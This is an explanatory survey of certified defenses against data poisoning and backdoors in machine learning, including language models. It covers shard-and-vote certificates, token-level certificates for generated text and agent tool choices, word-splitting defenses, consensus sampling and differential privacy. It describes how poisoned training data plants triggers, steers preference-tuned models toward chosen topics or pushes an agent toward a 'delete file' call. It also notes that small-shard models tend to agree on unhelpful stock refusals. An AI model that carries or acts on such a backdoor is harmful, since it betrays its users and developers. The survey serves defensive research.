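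A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea goes back to work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, a user can pick a random number, say 7, use the program to compute 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then use it again to add the two results. Each of the three steps has a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

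A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, such as the price of a house, if the true prices are close to a linear function of the house's features. The attacker may have corrupted the prediction for one particular house, so the defender estimates its price from two other points on a straight line with it, by extending the line through their predicted prices. The defender chooses the two points so that each, taken alone, looks like a random house. An accurate model can be wrong about only a small share of random houses, so both predictions are probably accurate. The defender repeats the process and takes the median estimate. This needs no clean data, and the number of predictions required does not depend on the number of features.

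Extending a line magnifies small errors, though. With n features, the basic guarantee allows the error to grow by a factor of 20n. For a model with 1,000 features, guaranteeing accuracy to within $10,000 would require the original predictions to be within 50 cents for most houses. An improved version reduces the growth to about n^0.9 if the true prices deviate from the linear function only through harmless random noise. Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials, which allow curves and products of features, but the magnification rises steeply with the polynomial's degree.

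For yes-or-no inputs, a defender can produce an entire clean model. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parity checks, each of which depends on whether an odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The method applies when the true labels are close to a function in which every parity check that appears has a substantial weight, such as a shallow decision tree or a function that depends on only a few inputs. A backdoor that changes few answers changes each weight only slightly, so the defender can still find the important parity checks in the suspect model and re-estimate their weights from clean examples. The resulting model is practically the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

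Cryptography does not help the attacker here, because these methods use only the model's answers and don't depend on distinguishing a backdoored model from an honest one. They also protect inputs that the attacker has chosen deliberately, which the game of Christiano and colleagues does not allow. However, the defender must know that the true labels are close to a function of the right kind, and the proofs assume that all permitted inputs are equally likely. The suspect model must also be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of clean examples. The proofs don't extend to language models, because nobody has a comparable description of the correct response to every prompt. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real systems.

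### Control of training and control of data

The full-access attacks require the attacker to choose the model's random numbers, set its parameters or obfuscate the finished network. A company that trains models for others or someone who uploads a checkpoint for others to download can do this, but someone who publishes poisoned web pages can't.

A customer who outsources training can partly close this gap. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that no single server controls the result. The trainer would then have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with those numbers. The protocol of Choi and colleagues, which derives the random seed from a hash of the training data, would similarly limit a trainer's ability to choose a convenient seed. But proofs of training still require far too much computation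 for large models. The approach also fails if the customer is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because the trainer then chooses the algorithm.

The 2022 paper suggests that if an attacker controls only the data, someone with full access could probably detect the backdoor, given how well existing statistical methods detect poisoning. This is an informal judgement about small classifiers, not a theorem, and it doesn't provide a test that would work on a large language model. Kaneko's theorem applies only once the developer has examples of the trigger. The known impossibility proofs therefore don't cover a developer who trains a model in-house on web text, but no proof guarantees that inspecting the model would reveal a backdoor.

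## Certificates from splitting the data and taking a vote

A developer who cannot find the poison in the data or in the finished model can still limit its effect by training many models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote of their predictions. Each poisoned example can then affect only one vote. The guarantee comes from counting votes, and it holds for any kind of model.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

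Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, set out the standard version:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by k decides which of k shards the example joins.
2. The developer trains one model on each shard, separately from the others.
3. Every model classifies the new input, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed list.

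Take a system that sorts email into folders, with 1,000 shards. For a new message, 620 models vote for "spam", 210 for "newsletters", and the other 170 votes are scattered over other folders. If an attacker inserts an email into the training data, the contents of one shard change, so at most one model and one vote can change. The same goes for deleting an email. At worst, each change takes a vote from "spam" and gives it to "newsletters", which narrows the gap by two. After 205 changes the count could be 415 each. If ties go to "spam", the certificate covers 205 changes. If they go to "newsletters", it covers only 204. In general, the certified radius is

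r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if it would lose one, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The proof requires strict separation between shards, so the hash must depend only on the example being assigned. If the developer assigned emails to shards in order of arrival, one inserted email would push all the later ones into different shards. Training must also give the same result every time, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each shard and fixed the random seed. Shared statistics can also break the separation. Levine and Feizi started from existing code that rescaled images using constants computed from the whole training set. This would have let one image affect every model, so they recomputed the constants for each shard.

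A replacement counts as two changes, so the radius of 204 covers 102 replacements. The radius can't exceed half the number of shards, even if all the models agree. Using more shards raises that limit but gives each model less training data.

### The first results

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three standard image collections. The last column shows how many insertions or deletions they could certify for at least half of the test images.

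| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs, ten classes) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
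| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

In 2020 these were among the first certificates for deep networks against attackers who can insert any examples into the training data. The MNIST result depends on the task being easy. With 3,000 shards, each model learned from only about 20 digits and got half of its answers wrong, but the mistakes were scattered, so the vote corrected most of them. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify, going from 50 shards to 250 raised the largest possible certificate from 25 changes to 125, but the typical certificate shrank because the models agreed less.

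If the attacker can change only the labels, every model can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels need splitting. With 1,000 shards, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.5% to 89.0%, and half the test images had certificates against 392 changed labels. The assumption does not hold for web text, where the attacker writes the text, but the result shows how much voting improves when the models share data the developer can trust.

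### Larger certificates from the same data

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses overlapping training sets. One setting divides the data into 1,600 pieces and builds 1,600 training sets of 32 pieces each, so each model is still trained on a fiftieth of the data and each example still reaches a fiftieth of the models. The method improves on the original by calculating the possible damage more exactly. In the original, the attacker can pick a shard whose model voted for the winner and change that vote. Here each example reaches a fixed group of 32 models, and the attacker gains nothing from those that already vote for the runner-up. Certified accuracy rose by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on the traffic signs, though the largest gains required training 32 times as many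 models.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the vote instead. The two classes with the most votes go to a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. In the email example, the 170 models that had chosen other folders would now vote for either "spam" or "newsletters". If 120 of them scored "spam" higher, it would win by 740 to 260, and the certificate could grow from about 205 changes to about 240. The calculation is more complicated, because the attacker could also eliminate "spam" in the first round or bring a third folder into the second. The certificate has to cover whichever of these attacks needs the fewest changes.

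A run-off needs no extra training and raised certified accuracy by up to about 4.7 points. For CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, training the models for the run-off took about 3 hours on one graphics card, while training 16 times as many models on overlapping sets took 47 hours. The run-off alone still had higher certified accuracy against attacks of 20 or more changes.

Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of 27 points, but little of it comes from the run-off. They trained several models on each shard with different random seeds and averaged the models' scores before the vote. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with each model trained on a fiftieth of the data.

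| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| With run-off | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| 32 averaged models per shard | 1,600 | 65.8% | 60.9% | 47.0% |
| 32 averaged models per shard with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 47.6% |

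The figures in the bottom row appear to be the highest that any of these voting methods has reached on CIFAR-10, but they deserve some caution. With 16 averaged models per shard, the method certified only 26.0% of images against 20 changes before the run-off, so doubling the number of models nearly doubled the result. The same doubling on the traffic signs raised certified accuracy only from 56.7% to 57.4%. Even if the bottom row is accurate, the method certified fewer than half of the images against an attacker who controls 0.04% of the data.

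Bagging, an older way of combining models, trains each model on a random sample of the data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved that bagging gives certificates too. If 100 of MNIST's 60,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 100 contains none of them about 85% of the time, so most models are unaffected. With 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of test images against 100 inserted, deleted or modified images. They also proved that nobody can certify more from the vote shares alone without assuming something about how the models learn.

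The exact vote shares in bagging depend on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues had to estimate them from the models they trained. This left a chance of up to 0.1% that at least one of their 10,000 certificates was wrong. Wang and colleagues object that this chance is bounded only for a fixed number of inputs, while a deployed service keeps receiving new ones. They add that Deep Partition Aggregation certified about 46% of CIFAR-10 images at ten changes and 34% at twenty, compared with less than 40% and 25% for bagging. However, a replacement counts as one change for bagging but two for Deep Partition Aggregation. At ten replacements, the figures are therefore 34% for Deep Partition Aggregation and less than 40% for bagging, so the order could well be reversed.

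All these figures are pessimistic because they are calculated as if the attacker could poison the data separately for each test image, using the full budget each time, whereas a real attacker poisons the data once. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates the largest number of predictions that a single attack could change. When Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for one inserted or deleted image on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 67.9% to 68.8%.

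More recent work extends the method to other kinds of data and attackers. For models that predict a number, such as a price, Hammoudeh replaces the majority vote with the median prediction. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers networks of linked items, such as users of a social network. The items can depend on one another, as long as each item is assigned to a shard independently of the others. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) aims to find the true radius rather than a lower bound, but only for attackers who change labels.

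### Triggers added after training

A backdoor attack alters both the training data and the input, but the vote protects only against changes to the training data. Suppose an attacker hides a trigger phrase in a spam email. A certificate for that email, phrase included, guarantees the same verdict that models trained on clean data would have given it. The backdoor therefore fails if the poison is within the radius calculated from the votes on the altered email and models trained on clean data would classify that email correctly. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) states the second condition as an assumption that the trigger would not work without the poison.

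That assumption is reasonable for a rare phrase or a small patch in the corner of a photograph. It is wrong for a trigger that would mislead even a model trained on clean data, such as a sticker that hides half of a road sign. The altered sign is then an adversarial example, and a certificate would only confirm that clean training leads to the same mistake.

The first condition is stricter than it looks, because the poison reduces the lead from which the developer calculates the certificate. Suppose the clean models would vote 620 to 210 for "spam" on the email with the trigger, and the attacker has poisoned 100 shards. The developer sees 520 votes to 310, which certifies the verdict against 104 changes, enough to show that the attack did not alter it. If the attacker had poisoned 150 shards, the count would be 470 to 360. The verdict would still be right, but the certificate would cover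 only 54 or 55 changes, and the developer could not tell that the attack had failed. In this example, the verdict stays correct with up to 204 poisoned emails, but a developer who sees only the poisoned votes can confirm it for at most 102.

Nobody can certify every possible trigger in advance, since each one creates a new input. But once the models have voted, calculating the radius takes almost no computation, so a system could do it for each email as it arrives and send emails with close votes to a person.

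Hammoudeh also studied attackers who control some features of both the training data and the test inputs. In the proposed defense, each model receives only part of every example, such as some of the pixels. A trigger confined to a few pixels then reaches only a few models, and the certificate covers the altered input directly. The defense offers no protection if the trigger is spread over the whole image.

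### A test on 1.28 million images

Wang and Feizi applied Deep Partition Aggregation to a much larger dataset, a version of ImageNet with 1,281,167 photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and sorted into 1,000 classes. Earlier experiments had used the same network for every shard, however little data it received. Wang and Feizi made the networks narrower as the number of shards grew, which kept total computation roughly the same.

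The table gives training time on one graphics card and the time to classify 50,000 test images. The next two columns show how often the first guess was right and how often the right class was among the top 100 guesses. The last column gives the largest certificate that the number of shards allows.

| Shards | Training | Classifying | First guess | Top 100 | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
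| 1 (ordinary training) | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds | 52.5% | 97.0% | none |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds | 35.9% | 92.7% | 1 change |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 30 seconds | 32.1% | 92.0% | 2 changes |
| 7 | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3 changes |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 56 seconds | 23.6% | 86.9% | 4 changes |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds | 18.3% | 83.2% | 8 changes |

Training took less computation with the vote than without it. Classification took up to six times as long, but the main drawback was lower accuracy. With 16 shards, the system lost about two-thirds of its accuracy, and its certificates covered at most eight poisoned images out of 1.28 million. Voting was also much less effective at correcting errors than it had been on MNIST. A single model trained on a sixteenth of the data was right 10.9% of the time, and the vote of all 16 was right only 18.3% of the time.

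As a rule of thumb for keeping accuracy high, Wang and Feizi suggest using no more shards than the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. A developer can estimate that number by training a single small model on part of the data. By the same rule, tasks with coarser answers allow more shards, as the smaller losses in the "top 100" column suggest.

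### What it would take to certify 250 documents

A certificate that covers the 250 documents of the gibberish attack requires a lead of 500 votes, or 501 if the winner would lose a tie. Even if every model agreed, the developer would need 501 shards to cover both cases.

Suppose a developer had 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and split them into 501 shards. Each shard would hold about 30 billion tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

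Training all 501 models would take about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, less than half a percent of what Meta used to train the Llama model. Running them would be more demanding, because all of their roughly 750 billion combined parameters would be used for every answer. The main problem is that each model would be very weak by current standards. The developer could use the saved computing power for larger models or more passes over each shard, but neither would fully make up for the missing text. The ImageNet results give little reason to expect voting to restore the lost ability on hard tasks.

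Perfect agreement is also unrealistic. If 70% of the models chose the winner and 20% the runner-up, certifying the answer against 250 insertions would take about 1,000 shards, each with enough text to train a model of 750 million parameters. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so a system that writes free text requires further techniques.

Shards would be harder to keep separate than they were for images. Developers usually remove duplicates by comparing documents across the whole dataset, and they may train quality filters and the tokenizer on web data. An inserted page that affected any of these steps could affect every shard. The developer would have to carry out these steps within each shard or base them on trusted data. Post-training the models on one shared set of examples would cause the same problem.

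The certificate does not depend on how long a poisoned document is, as long as the whole document goes to one shard, where it can affect only one vote. The developer could also hash the website's address instead of the text, so that everything on one site goes to the same shard. The certificate would then count websites, and an attacker would have to control more than 250 of them to exceed the certified limit. However, big sites with many authors, such as Wikipedia, would make the shards very uneven. Wang and Feizi mention another variant that splits the data by date of collection, which protects against attackers who started too late or were active too briefly.

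### Why the real protection may be stronger

The calculation for pretraining assumes that one bad document is enough to control a whole model. A certificate has to allow for this worst case, but actual attacks usually need far more documents. Wang and Feizi tested this on ImageNet by adding a trigger to some training images and changing their labels. With a one-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 67.4% of the time against an ordinary model and 0.4% of the time against 16 shards, although a certificate for 16 shards can cover at most eight images.

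A more conspicuous trigger, a black square of 16 by 16 pixels, was harder to stop. With 32 poisoned images, splitting the data cut the attack's success rate from 70.3% to 22.5%. With 1,281, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time whether or not the data was split.

Wang and Feizi attribute the protection to the small number of poisoned examples each model sees. Splitting the data 16 ways leaves each shard with about the same share of poison but only a sixteenth as many poisoned examples. The model then often memorises those few images without learning to react to the trigger in others. If an attack's success depended only on the share of poison, splitting the data would not help beyond what the certificate guarantees.

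This is encouraging for defense against attacks like the gibberish backdoor, whose success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents. The 501 models in the illustration would be within the range of model sizes tested in those experiments, where 100 poisoned documents were too few. If each model took more than 100 documents to poison successfully, an attacker would need over 25,000 to control a majority, a hundred times the number in the certificate. That figure is extrapolated from one kind of attack, and better-designed poison might need fewer documents. The success of the covert preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted depended on the share of poisoned examples, so splitting the data would probably do little against them.

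Some of this extra protection can be proved. If a developer can show that a particular model withstands several bad examples, the attacker needs more of them to change that model's vote, and Hammoudeh's certificates for numerical predictions take this into account. Such proofs about a single model are difficult for large neural networks.

Models that learn more from less data would also help, because the developer could use more shards without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture, tested this by training on more varied altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, models reached about the same accuracy with half the data, and the vote could withstand roughly twice as many changes. On the traffic signs, the number of changes it could withstand more than tripled.

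The quickest way to train a language model on little data is to start from a pretrained one. Jia and colleagues did something similar with images by training their models on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which they assumed to be clean. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose significantly. A language model developer could split only the fine-tuning data and start every model from the same pretrained checkpoint. Using a few hundred shards would be much more practical at that stage. But the certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data, and a backdoor planted during pretraining would be present in every model.

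## Certificates for generated text and tool calls

An email filter picks from a short list of folders, so its models' votes concentrate on a few answers. A language model picks from roughly 100,000 tokens at every step, so a 20-token answer has about 10^100 possible forms. If 20 models each write a complete answer to the same question, they will probably write 20 different ones, even if all 20 mean the same thing. No answer then has more votes than the others, so splitting the training data among the models and taking a vote certifies nothing.

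The models could vote on one token at a time, which keeps the list of options manageable. But every token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the models have agreed on "I cannot" and now vote for "help". The certificate for "help" applies only if the text so far is "I cannot", so it no longer applies if the attacker can change "cannot" to "can".

In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker published a method that deals with both problems, at least for small models and for data used after pretraining.

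### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees. An output is stable at a given poisoning budget if no attack within that budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no attack within the budget can make the model produce a harmful output that the developer named in advance.

Stability applies the usual classifier guarantee to text, and it is very strict. If poisoned data makes a model write "I'm sorry" instead of "Sorry", the output is not stable, even though the change is harmless. Such a change does not count against validity. For a question about cleaning products, the developer might specify the phrase "mix bleach with ammonia" and ask how much poisoned data it would take to make the model write it.

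Validity certificates can also be larger, because it is harder to make a chosen option win than to make the current winner lose. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how much harder. Suppose 20 models, each fine-tuned on its own shard, vote on which tool an agent should use. Twelve choose "read file", six choose "search files" and two choose "delete file". One poisoned example can change at most one vote. Moving three votes from "read file" to "search files" ties them at nine each, so it takes three or four changes to alter the winner, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

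An attacker who wants "delete file" needs more. The cheapest plan always takes votes from whichever option is currently ahead:

| Votes changed | Read file | Search files | Delete file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Five changes are enough if "delete" wins ties, and six if it doesn't. Once the leader is tied with the runner-up, the attacker has to take votes from both, then from the top three, and so on. The algorithm follows this plan and counts the changes. Any other plan would take votes from options that weren't keeping "delete" from winning, so no smaller attack can succeed.

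The advantage is greatest when the top two options are close. With votes of 9, 8 and 3, changing one vote can change the winner, but making the third option win takes four or five changes. A developer who only needs to rule out the third option can get a useful certificate even from such a close vote.

### Longer outputs

For longer outputs, the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, and vote on the next. The certificate for the whole passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it. This suits stability, which fails if any token changes. For validity it is stricter than necessary, because an attacker who wants the complete phrase has to force every token in it, so preventing one would stop the attack. Ghitu and Wicker require that the attacker be unable to force any of the tokens, even when the model has already written the words before it.

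Voting on every token is slow, since all the models must finish before any of them can continue. Each model can instead write several tokens by itself before the models vote on the whole phrase. With five-token phrases, checking for a harmful output takes about a fifth of the computation. However, the vote can split between phrases that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

In Ghitu and Wicker's tests with five-token phrases, later phrases in an answer had larger certificates than earlier ones because the models agreed on stock refusals such as "I can't help you with that". Ghitu and Wicker think the small amount of data in each shard made these refusals more common. A large certificate for generated text may therefore mean only that the models gave the same unhelpful answer.

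The third version covers several prompts or several turns of a conversation together. If a model gives dangerous advice and the user asks "Are you sure?", the attack fails unless the model stands by the advice. The same poisoned examples have to work both times, so an attacker may need more of them. Ghitu and Wicker calculate the worst case with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices, such as whether to attack a given shard.

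### Choosing a tool

Tool calls suit this method because the agent again chooses from a fixed list. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. They used LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of OLMo 2, with about one billion parameters, on each shard. They counted a call to any tool other than the intended one as a harmful output.

| | No fine-tuning | 500 models, LoRA on all layers | 500 models, LoRA on last three layers |
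|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool chosen | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| Median certified radius | not applicable | 249 | 163 |
| Time per request on one graphics card | 0.3 seconds | 150 seconds | about 25 seconds |

With 500 shards, the radius cannot exceed 250, so the models were almost unanimous for at least half of the test requests. The radius of 249 is 0.5% of the training set, but replacing an example counts as two changes, so the certificate covers only about 124 replacements.

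The 40% in the first column is the accuracy of a model that never sees the fine-tuning data, and so is immune to any poison in it. The benefit of the certified system is therefore the 27 points it adds, which came with strong protection. But Ghitu and Wicker do not compare the vote with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, which would show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. They also report accuracy and radius separately. If 67% of the choices were correct and at least half had a radius of 249 or more, the share with both could be anywhere from 17% to 67%.

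Running the 500 models in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but would require 500 times the hardware. Ghitu and Wicker describe speed as an open problem.

The test also measured only which tool the agent chose. An agent that correctly chooses "send email" can still send the email to the attacker. The address is free text and would need its own certificate.

### Preference training

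Free text gave much weaker results. Ghitu and Wicker trained three small models on a public Anthropic dataset in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Here they used only 20 shards, so no certificate could cover more than about ten changes.

The table shows the average number of tokens at the start of an answer that an attacker could not alter. The results are for the run-off vote, which did best.

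| Changed examples | OLMo, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Qwen1.5, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

With one changed example, the guarantee covered eight tokens, or about six English words, which left the rest of a typical answer unprotected. With nine changed examples, it covered about one token. A plain vote guaranteed only about six tokens with one change and at most half a token with nine.

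Validity lasted longer. In each case, the harmful output was the dataset's more helpful but potentially unsafe answer. On average, the certificates ruled out the first 20 to 25 tokens of that answer with one change, and the first eight or nine with nine changes.

When Ghitu and Wicker certified prompts in groups of 100, the reported validity figures rose sharply and look too high. For OLMo at nine changes, the share of prompts whose first token could not be made harmful rose from 54.8% to 99.0%. The equivalent calculation for stability raised that figure only from 45.5% to 46.3%. The smaller gain is more plausible, because a poisoned shard is poisoned for every prompt.

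Suppose 13 of the 20 models choose a safe token, none choose the harmful one, and the other seven votes are scattered. An attacker can make the harmful token win by changing seven well-chosen shards, and about 90% of all possible sets of nine shards would also work. An attacker who controls nine shards should therefore succeed on many such prompts at once. About 17% of the prompts had already lost their individual certificates at seven changes, so it is hard to see how only 1% could be vulnerable at nine. As printed, the optimisation problem lets the attacker change only shards that already vote for the harmful token, which is the reverse of what the explanation says. This could be a misprint. Until somebody has checked the calculation, the figures from the individual certificates are the ones to rely on.

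Ghitu and Wicker also ran a real attack, far too large for any certificate to cover. They poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They measured success by how much more often the subject appeared than in a cleanly trained model's answers. In the worst case, the attack had a 48.9% success rate against a single model, and a vote of 20 models reduced this to 5.7%. The vote also kept success below 6% in every other case.

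Splitting the data may not explain all of that drop. Each of the 20 models trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so each had less time to learn anything, including the backdoor. Voting also suppresses whatever most of the models would not write at that point in the text. If all 20 had a backdoor that worked 40% of the time, the vote could still suppress it most of the time. A single model trained for 250 steps would have been a useful comparison.

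### Poison from earlier stages

These certificates do not account for poisoning of the starting model. If that model acquired a backdoor during pretraining, its copies might all vote for the attacker's output, which would then receive the largest possible certificate.

A backdoor in the starting model can still help an attacker after later training seems to have removed it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples used for fine-tuning, and found that preference training on clean data reduced the attack's success to almost nothing. When they also poisoned 1% of the preference pairs, the attack succeeded nearly every time. Poisoning only the preference data took 2% to achieve the same result. A certificate for the preference stage would still be true, but its threat model doesn't cover an attacker who can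 poison both stages.

Ghitu and Wicker also list backdoors with triggers and attacks through the prompt as open problems.

### Splitting words instead of examples

An earlier method, *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023), covers triggers directly, but only for sorting texts into categories. A hash function assigns every word in the language to one of a few groups, say seven, and each of seven models receives only the words in its own group, both in training and in use. If the trigger is the word "cf", it always lands in the same group, so it can mislead only one of the seven models no matter how many training examples contain it.

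A trigger of three different words reaches at most three groups. The certified size of a trigger is therefore half the winner's lead, as with shards, but measured in trigger words rather than poisoned examples. This is a big advantage when the attacker has poisoned a lot of data. Pei and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 10%, whereas methods that split by example could tolerate less than 1% on the same tasks. To protect against triggers based on sentence structure, they also sort the words in each group into a fixed order, so the original order has no effect.

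When the attacker also changes labels, the proof rules out harm from the trigger words but not from the false labels. This is because it compares the poisoned model with one trained on the same false labels but without the trigger words.

Pei and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018, on film reviews, offensive posts and news stories, with three, five or seven groups. With seven groups, even a unanimous vote protects against at most three trigger words. More groups would leave each model fewer words to read. A jumbled seventh of a news story may be enough to tell sport from business, but a model could not learn to write a sentence from such text alone.

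### Harm that nobody has described

A validity certificate for "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "combine ammonia and bleach", because that is a different sequence of tokens. A developer can list every wrong choice among 150 tools, but nobody can list every harmful free-text answer, let alone every wording of it.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid the list. Their method takes several models, of which at least a certain number, s, are assumed to be safe, though nobody knows which:

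1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the models would have written exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of them all.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R attempts, give no answer.

An answer that only a bad model would write has almost no chance of passing the third step. Kalai and colleagues proved that

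risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

where risk is the probability of a harmful answer. Suppose two of three models are safe, meaning that each gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and R is 10. The combined system then gives one at most once in 100,000 times, even if the third model is entirely under an attacker's control. The proof works for any set of answers one might call harmful, so the developer never has to define the set.

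Kalai and colleagues' method would also suit split training data, though they did not design it for that. If each model learned from its own shard and the attacker poisoned only a few shards, the models from the clean shards could serve as the safe ones. But training on clean data would have to produce safe models, which voting cannot ensure.

The drawback is that the system often returns nothing. If the two safe models share 20% of their probability, the guarantee allows a refusal rate of up to 35% with ten attempts. This overlap can be far smaller for long texts, because it may shrink exponentially with length. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for short, tightly specified answers such as a chemical formula. In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned one of those pictures, and with four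 attempts it always returned something. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never refuses and that excludes models it identifies as unsafe for the task.

### Other ways to count and limit the damage

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates, and similar ones, count poisoned examples. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong measure for a developer who buys data from four suppliers, one of whom is dishonest, because that supplier can corrupt everything it delivers. The developer could give each supplier its own shard and count bad suppliers instead, but a vote among four models tolerates at most one.

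Narang and colleagues fine-tune one model per supplier and combine the models' predictions token by token, keeping only the changes from the original model that all of them support. They use the combination to write new answers to the training prompts, then fine-tune a single fresh model on those answers, so only one model has to run for each request. In one test, four models learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned from bad medical advice. The final model gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of its medical answers and classified 86% to 88% of the requests correctly, compared with 66% before fine-tuning.

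Requiring unanimity also lets one supplier block something useful. When only three of four datasets taught the harmless habit of ending each answer with a joke, a unanimous rule removed the habit completely. Requiring agreement from three of the four restored it, but in the medical test the same rule let through bad advice in 36 of 80 answers when three suppliers were bad.

None of this comes with a proof. A certificate could still hold after the final step only if it covered every token of every rewritten answer, so that the fresh model trained on the same text with or without the attack. Ghitu and Wicker's stable stretches of eight tokens or fewer fall far short of this requirement.

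A guarantee can be proved without voting if the attacker can only swap which of two answers is marked as preferred. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how strongly each swap could affect training and discard the K pairs with the largest possible effect, where K is the most swaps the attacker can make. They prove a limit on how far any K swaps can then move the trained model from the one that clean data would have produced. The limit applies to the model as a whole and doesn't guarantee that any particular word of its output stays the same. It also applies only to models that score answers by adding up fixed features, not to full language models, whose features change during training.

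## Certificates from limiting the influence of each training example

Voting keeps each poisoned example out of most models' training data, but each model then learns from only a fraction of the data. A developer who wants one model trained on everything needs another kind of proof. They can change the training so that no single example has much effect, or calculate the most damage that a given number of poisoned examples could do.

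### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A hospital that publishes a model trained on patient records doesn't want outsiders to work out whether a certain person was a patient. If training is partly random and each record has little effect, the hospital could easily have got the same model without that person's record. The same property limits poisoning, because an example that barely affects the model can't do it much harm.

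A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. Let S be the set of spam filters that would let a certain scam through. Suppose clean training produces a filter in S once in 1,000 runs, ε is 1 and δ is negligible. One poisoned email can then raise the chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, whatever the email contains.

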